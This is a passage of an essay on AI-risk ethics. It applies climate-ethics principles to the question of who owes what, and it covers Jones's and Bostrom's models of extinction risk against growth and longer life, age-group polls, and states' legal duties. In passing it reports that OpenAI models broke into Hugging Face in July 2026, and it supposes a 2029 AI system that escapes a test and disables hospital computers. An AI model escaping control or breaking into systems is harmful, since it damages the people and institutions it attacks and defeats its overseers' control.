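The public is the hardest case. In May 2023 newspaper readers learned that famous scientists feared extinction from AI, but that LeCun, who was just as famous, did not. They could not tell who was right. Readers in 1988 were in much the same position when Hansen testified about warming and many of his colleagues thought he had spoken too soon. Both groups of readers still knew enough to ask their representatives what they were doing about the danger. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cites a poll in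 which 61 per cent of Americans already believed that AI threatened humanity's future. The best date for the public is therefore 2023 as well, though anyone waiting for evidence from real systems can fairly say that it came only in July 2026.

Dating everyone's responsibility from 2026 would excuse too much; Altman had signed the extinction statement before OpenAI built the models that broke into Hugging Face. The choice between 2014 and 2023 matters less than the equivalent choice did for the climate, because AI systems from those years, unlike old emissions, add almost nothing to the danger today.

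## Who owes what on AI risk

Two people who learned of the danger from advanced AI on the same day may owe very different things. A chief executive who read the extinction statement in May 2023 could change how the company tested its models, while a schoolteacher who read it could vote and write to a representative. Nearly all the harm that people fear from AI lies in the future, so most of what anyone owes today is work to prevent it, and people owe little so far for past damage.

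### Five principles from the climate debate

Philosophers have borrowed five principles from climate ethics for dividing up this kind of work in AI: effectiveness, equality, desert, need and ability. They are broader than the polluter pays, beneficiary pays and ability to pay principles because they apply to tasks as well as money.

If the work should go to whoever can do it most effectively, it goes mainly to large companies, rich governments and international bodies. The answer is much the same if it should go to those who deserve to bear it. In the climate debate, people usually deserve a larger share because of damage they have already done, but AI developers have done less damage so far, so their share has to depend on the risks they create. A driver who races through a village at night wrongs the people asleep there even if he hits nobody, and a company that trains a dangerous system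 is in a similar position.

Climate negotiators often excuse poor countries from part of the burden, which is fair when the burden is financial. Responsibility for steering AI is different because it brings influence over the technology. A small country that leaves AI safety to others may have no say when they write the rules. People who are given responsibility should also have influence. It would be absurd for a government to tell nurses to guard against bad medical AI but give them no say in buying it.

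People differ too much in knowledge and power to divide the work equally. A more realistic aim is to share the risks and benefits of AI more equally, which probably requires involving more kinds of people in the decisions. Ability limits how far all the other principles apply, but people can become more able. If there is good reason for more people to help steer AI, those who understand it have a duty to teach them.

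Most of the work therefore falls to companies, governments and specialists if it is divided by effectiveness, desert or ability, while equality and need are reasons to involve others. But giving AI companies most of the responsibility also gives them most of the influence, including over their own supervision. One remedy is to keep companies responsible for making their systems safe but let someone else decide whether they have succeeded.

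### One accident and five people

Suppose that in 2029 an AI system escapes from a test and disables hospital computers in several countries, causing $20 billion in damage. Five parties have some connection with it.

The developer is a company that has trained large models since 2021. A shareholder, aged 70, bought shares in it for $10,000 in 2026 and sold them for $40,000 in 2028. A legislator, aged 52, joined the technology committee in 2022 and twice voted against compulsory outside tests. A researcher, aged 78, published a training method in 1995 that the system depends on, and retired in 2011. A student, aged 20, pays $20 a month for the company's chatbot.

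Under the polluter pays principle, the developer owes nearly everything, because it knew of this kind of danger and could have acted otherwise. The researcher also helped to cause the accident, since the system might not exist without his method. But in 1995 no such system existed and most experts doubted that one soon would, so his ignorance was excusable. A rule strict enough to make him pay would also have to make the inventors of the transistor pay.

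The legislator is a harder case. She knew of the danger and had the power to reduce it, so she meets both conditions for blame. But she did not build or sell AI, and the polluter pays principle hardly applies to people whose fault is failing to act. She may therefore deserve more blame than anyone else outside the company, yet owe no more money than any other taxpayer.

Only the beneficiary-pays principle applies to the shareholder. She gained 30,000 dollars and sold her shares before the accident, so she bears none of the company's losses. Bell and Caney proposed that innocent polluters owe no more than they gained. If the same limit applies to her, she owes at most 30,000 dollars, part of which a government could collect through a tax on such gains. The student benefited too, but she paid a fair price for an ordinary service, and buying a product does not normally make the customer liable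 for its maker's negligence.

The company and the taxpayers are best able to pay, but money is only one way to help prevent an accident. The legislator has a vote on the committee. The retired researcher has a reputation, free time and no employer to offend, so journalists and ministers may listen to him when they would ignore the student. Even though he owes nothing for the accident, he could still owe a good deal of effort to prevent the next one.

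| | Blame | Payment for the damage | Task of preventing another accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Heavy | Nearly all of it | Test its systems, fix them, and hold back those it cannot fix |
| Shareholder | Slight | Up to 30,000 dollars | Ask about safety before investing again |
| Legislator | Considerable | Her taxes | Pass a law on testing |
| Retired researcher | None | None | Testify, advise and teach |
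| Student | None | None | Vote, and learn enough to judge |

This scheme works for 20 billion dollars. If the damage were 3 trillion, and the developer and its insurers could find 300 billion, victims and taxpayers would bear nine-tenths of the loss. After an extinction there would be nobody to pay or to receive payment. The polluter pays principle can therefore deal with catastrophes only if the polluter pays beforehand. If a system had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing 3 trillion dollars' worth of damage, a fee equal to the expected loss would be:

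0.001 × 3 trillion = 3 billion dollars a year

A government could charge an AI developer a fee based on the probability that its system causes harm, and spend the money on safety research. The developer could lower the fee by reducing the risk. Nobody can estimate that probability well, but charging nothing amounts to estimating it at zero, which is harder to defend than a rough estimate.

### Cohort or role

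In 2014 the Baby Boomers were 50 to 68 years old, Generation X 34 to 49 and Millennials 18 to 33. In 2023 they were 59 to 77, 43 to 58 and 27 to 42. Everyone in these three cohorts was an adult at both dates, so all three fare the same on the test of knowledge and the chance to act. Counting to the end of 2026, each has had 12 adult years since 2014, or three since 2023. The oldest members of Generation Z, who turned 18 in 2015, have had 11 since 2014. On climate change, counting from 1979, the oldest Boomers have had more than twice as many adult years as Millennials born in 1985.

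The people with the most control over AI also come from all three cohorts.

| | Born | Cohort | Position at the start of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 1947 | Boomer | Researcher at Google |
| Yann LeCun | 1960 | Boomer | Chief AI scientist at Meta |
| Yoshua Bengio | 1964 | Boomer | Professor in Montreal |
| Elon Musk | 1971 | Generation X | Head of Tesla, about to found an AI company |
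| Demis Hassabis | 1976 | Generation X | Head of DeepMind |
| Dario Amodei | 1983 | Millennial | Head of Anthropic |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 1984 | Millennial | Head of Meta |
| Sam Altman | 1985 | Millennial | Head of OpenAI |

Eight famous people are enough to show that the charge against the Boomers does not apply to AI, although they are not a representative sample. Boomers did much of the early science, but the executives who decide what to build next were 41 to 55 in 2026. The political leaders with power over AI are older. Donald Trump was born in 1946 and Xi Jinping in 1953.

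Birth year does not predict opinions about the danger very well either. Bengio and LeCun are four years apart and shared a prize for related work, but they disagree about the risk of extinction. Altman signed the 2023 statement and Zuckerberg, a year older, did not. Their roles set these four apart from everyone else. What people owe depends almost entirely on their role, though age matters more for what they stand to lose. A nurse born in 1985 has no more control over AI than a nurse born in 1955, and both have far less than Altman.

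### How the danger differs from climate change

Billions of people burn fossil fuels, but only a handful of companies can build the most advanced AI systems. This makes blame easier to assign and means an agreement has to bind fewer parties. But each party is also more dangerous, because one reckless AI developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If one of five equal emitters breaks a promise to stop, the other four still prevent four-fifths of the emissions. If each of five AI developers has an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping a promise to pause, the chance that all five keep it is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent.

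The harm may also come within years, so most of an AI developer's victims would already be alive and able to respond, unlike the victims in Gardiner's model. AI is therefore closer to an ordinary tragedy of the commons, which is more hopeful because rivals who are alive at the same time can inspect, threaten and pay each other.

Old models, unlike old emissions, do no continuing harm, so little damage has accumulated, but knowledge has. A company can delete an old model, but it can't unpublish a training method or recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Each year also adds chip factories, data centres and people who depend on AI for their income, so stopping becomes more expensive, as it did when countries built more coal plants. Most of what has accumulated with AI is useful, unlike carbon dioxide in the air.

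The people building advanced AI may also be its victims. An oil executive aged 60 in 1980 could expect to die before the worst of global warming, while an AI executive aged 41 would probably die in an AI catastrophe along with everyone else. This gives him a strong reason to be careful, but competition can outweigh it. Suppose he believes that a rival will build the system anyway, with a 12 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that the risk is 10 per cent if his company builds it first. By his estimate, going ahead lowers the risk by two percentage points and makes him a fortune, though both companies would be safer if they both stopped. Being exposed to a risk does not give anyone the right to impose it on others. A student faces the same chance of death as the executive but has no fortune to gain and no say in the decision.

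### Which climate arguments survive

Shue's argument about the last people able to act applies at least as well to AI. If a system could escape human control permanently, only people alive before it exists can prevent that. The duty to investigate also applies, and is more urgent because the danger may arrive within a few years.

The long dispute over innocent polluters matters much less for AI. Many people before 2014 were excusably ignorant of the danger, but their work did almost no damage that would need compensating. If the most harmful systems are built, the people who build them will have known of the danger. The non-identity problem also mostly doesn't apply, because most of the possible victims have already been born. It applies only to the people whom an extinction would prevent from being born.

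Paying for prevention can be justified without a theory of justice between generations. The American economist Charles Jones calculated what prevention is worth to people already alive. Policymakers in the United States value a life at about 10 million dollars, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars a person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. Spread over 20 years, that could justify spending 5 per cent of national income annually, depending on how much safety the money buys. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a fuller model and finds that spending at least 1 per cent a year is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing. For comparison, the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of its income during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly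 0.3 per cent.

Unlike the climate arguments, this argument counts only what living people would lose, but they may also gain from taking the risk.

### What people might accept in return for growth

AI could make people much richer and might cure diseases that kill them. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for this. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity. A year of life in the United States is worth about 250,000 dollars and average consumption is about 40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. People should go on using AI as long as:

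yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

At the start, the left side is 1% × 6 = 6%, which is below 10%, so they should continue. As they get richer, extra goods matter less to them and life becomes worth more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the yearly risk is 2% instead, the left side starts at 12%, so they should stop at once.

How soon they reach ten depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar (economists call this logarithmic utility), consumption has to rise 55-fold. That takes 40 years, with a one in three chance of extinction along the way. If doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, people should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4 per cent.

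Jones then considered a single gamble, in which people face the whole risk on the day they adopt AI. He also allowed for the possibility that AI would halve the death rate and so double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth | Highest risk worth taking for growth alone | Highest risk worth taking if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
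| About a half | 35% | 57% |
| A quarter | 5% | 29% |
| An eighth | 2% | 26% |

Longer life raises the acceptable risk far more than greater wealth does. In the middle row, even infinite consumption raises it only from 5 to 7 per cent, because there is a limit to how much people can enjoy consumption. Extra years do not lose their value in this way, and they can be weighed directly against the years that extinction would destroy.

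Jones made up the yearly risks for illustration and did not present the results as a judgement on AI. He left out research that might make AI safer, and he treated a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, though many people would consider the first much worse. He also noted that poor people have more to gain from growth than rich people, and so more reason to gamble. Yet rich people in rich countries currently make most of the decisions.

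### What delay costs the old

Everybody in Jones's model faces the same death rate, whatever their age. In reality an 80-year-old has much less time to wait for a cure than a 20-year-old. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examined what people now alive should want if they consider only the length and quality of their own lives. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a risky operation. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy when:

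(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%

The 97 per cent limit is so high because the calculation assumes a very long life, and Bostrom does not recommend accepting that much risk. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. The limit also depends on age, which puts the interests of older and younger people in conflict. With 20 extra years, someone with 10 years left gains on average if the risk is below 67 per cent (1 − 10/30), while someone with 60 years left gains only if it is below 25 per cent (1 − 60/80).

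The conflict is sharper over when to launch. Suppose superintelligence carries a 20 per cent risk today, and five years of safety research would halve it. An 80-year-old has, say, a 30 per cent chance of dying in those five years, and a 20-year-old half a per cent. Their chances of surviving both the wait and the launch are:

launch now: 80% for both

wait, aged 20: 0.995 × 0.9 ≈ 90%

wait, aged 80: 0.7 × 0.9 = 63%

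The student should want to wait, while the 80-year-old should want to launch now. Bostrom adds that people who are ill or poor may also have reason to prefer an earlier date, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually shorten the best delay. In most of his models, the best delay is months or a few years. He suggests moving quickly until an advanced AI system exists and then pausing briefly before its full release, because researchers can learn most about its safety once they can study the real system.

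One objection is that someone who dies at 85 has already had a full life, so the years the young might lose should count for more. Bostrom rejects this. He thinks people undervalue extra years because old age now usually brings illness, and he cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

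Bostrom is probably right that old people have as strong an interest in living as anyone else. The comparison with surgery is less convincing, because a patient with heart disease may accept a dangerous operation for himself, but he may not make his healthy granddaughter undergo it too. Launching superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who would refuse it. Bostrom also sets aside people not yet born, whose claims would count heavily against a risk of extinction, and he says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

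People's interests also do not determine their conclusions. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who gives his age as 58, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances and worries that AI may prevent him from reaching 65. Old people may also want to delay AI for their grandchildren's sake, though Bostrom points out that the young love their grandparents too and thinks the two effects roughly cancel out.

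The conflict would shrink if narrower AI systems could find treatments for ageing without the dangers of superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that such treatments could justify a much longer wait, since more people would survive it. Governments can therefore help the old without endangering the young by funding medical research that does not depend on the most dangerous systems. This research may be slower, and some people will die whom faster progress might have saved.

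### What the polls show by age

If people formed their opinions from these sums, the old would want AI sooner and the young would want to slow it down. Some recent American polls fit this pattern. In an October 2026 survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 70 per cent of adults under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, against 60 per cent of those aged 60 and over (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a national poll in which 65 per cent of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over.

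Polls differ on which generation is more cautious about AI. In a 2025 survey described in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 91 per cent of Boomers wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right, compared with 74 per cent of Generation Z and 63 per cent of Millennials. The wording of the question seems to matter a great deal. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found that voters under 30 favoured a careful approach more than those aged 65 and over. When the same pollsters asked a month later whether the use of AI was moving too fast, the older group more often said yes, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026).

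Young people's views have also changed quickly. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 55 per cent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, the first majority in that age group since Pew began asking in 2021. That only brought them level with people in their thirties and forties and those aged 65 and over. Worry about jobs probably explains more of the change than fear of extinction does, since 73 per cent of the under-30s expected AI to reduce employment, up from 61 per cent two years earlier. However, in a May 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 45 per cent of adults under 30 thought AI likely to bring economic gains for everyone, compared with fewer than a third of those aged 45 and over.

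These polls did not include a choice between a longer life and a risk of extinction, so they cannot show how old people would choose. On most questions, age groups differ by 10 or 15 points, in either direction, and majorities of both old and young usually want more caution. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that opinions did not closely follow age. Most people hoped for medical discoveries and wanted to slow AI down without stopping it. Bostrom proposes something similar, though he would go slowly only near the end.

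### Present needs and old disappointments

The interests of people not yet born complicate the choice further. Longtermists give great weight to the very large number of people who may live later, while critics fear that this could excuse neglecting or even harming people today. In response to this dispute, Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity* for a "multigenerational bioethics" that would weigh future risks together with present needs and draw on several ethical traditions.

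Because AI may become dangerous within decades, it matters less whether we put living people or future generations first, since the same precautions protect both. Their interests can still conflict over timing. An 80-year-old who is ill needs a cure now, and a long delay in AI development might help later generations but harm her. It is right to consider both groups, but that doesn't settle how many years of delay to accept for a given reduction in risk.

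People of different ages also have to work together on safety, and mistrust can make that harder. Many who feared AI before that fear was common tried to warn universities and governments, and met indifference or ridicule. Some concluded that such institutions would never listen, and newcomers can pick up that view from them. It is a poor guide now because the evidence has changed. An official who thought an argument sounded like science fiction in 2015 may listen to it after the break-in of July 2026.

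Some veterans reply that they are experienced, not bitter. Young people in most movements overestimate how easily they can change large institutions, and a politician who has learned to mention AI risk may not have thought about it any harder. Events so far partly support each side. Public discussion has changed faster than the pessimists expected, but President Trump's refusal to slow development shows how little being heard can achieve. Early campaigners owe newcomers an honest account of what they tried and why it failed, and newcomers should test whether those reasons still hold.

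### Whether states have a legal duty

An institution has to decide between the student and the 80-year-old, and only governments can bind both of them and the developers. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to act. They rely first on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures if delay could lead to irreversible harm. They hold that this is a general principle of international law, so it is not limited to environmental treaties. Human rights law also requires states to take active steps to protect life. They conclude that these rules together oblige states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even though nobody knows how large that risk is.

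The International Court of Justice could demand "stringent" care over the climate because the risk was beyond dispute. A government can still dispute the risk from AI, so the argument relies on the precautionary principle. This is its weakest point, because lawyers disagree about what the principle requires and how far it binds states that have not accepted it in a treaty. Until a court or a treaty adopts the conclusion, a government can ignore it without much legal danger.

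The right to life also protects people who will die of cancer if a treatment comes late. A state that banned all advanced AI as a precaution would risk their lives. Precaution still favours protection against extinction because, as Jonas argued, people can make up for a late benefit but not for the end of humanity. But patients would still die during the delay, which is a good reason to prefer rules that target the most dangerous systems. A state could require developers to assess risks before training, admit outside inspectors and stop if a system fails its tests, while leaving most medical AI alone.

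Such a duty would fall most heavily on the United States and China, where the leading developers work. A country with no developers cannot inspect a model in a foreign laboratory, but it can refuse to let an untested system into its market, offer experts to an international inspectorate and press the United States and China to agree. If it has neither the experts nor the bargaining power, its richer neighbours should help it acquire them.
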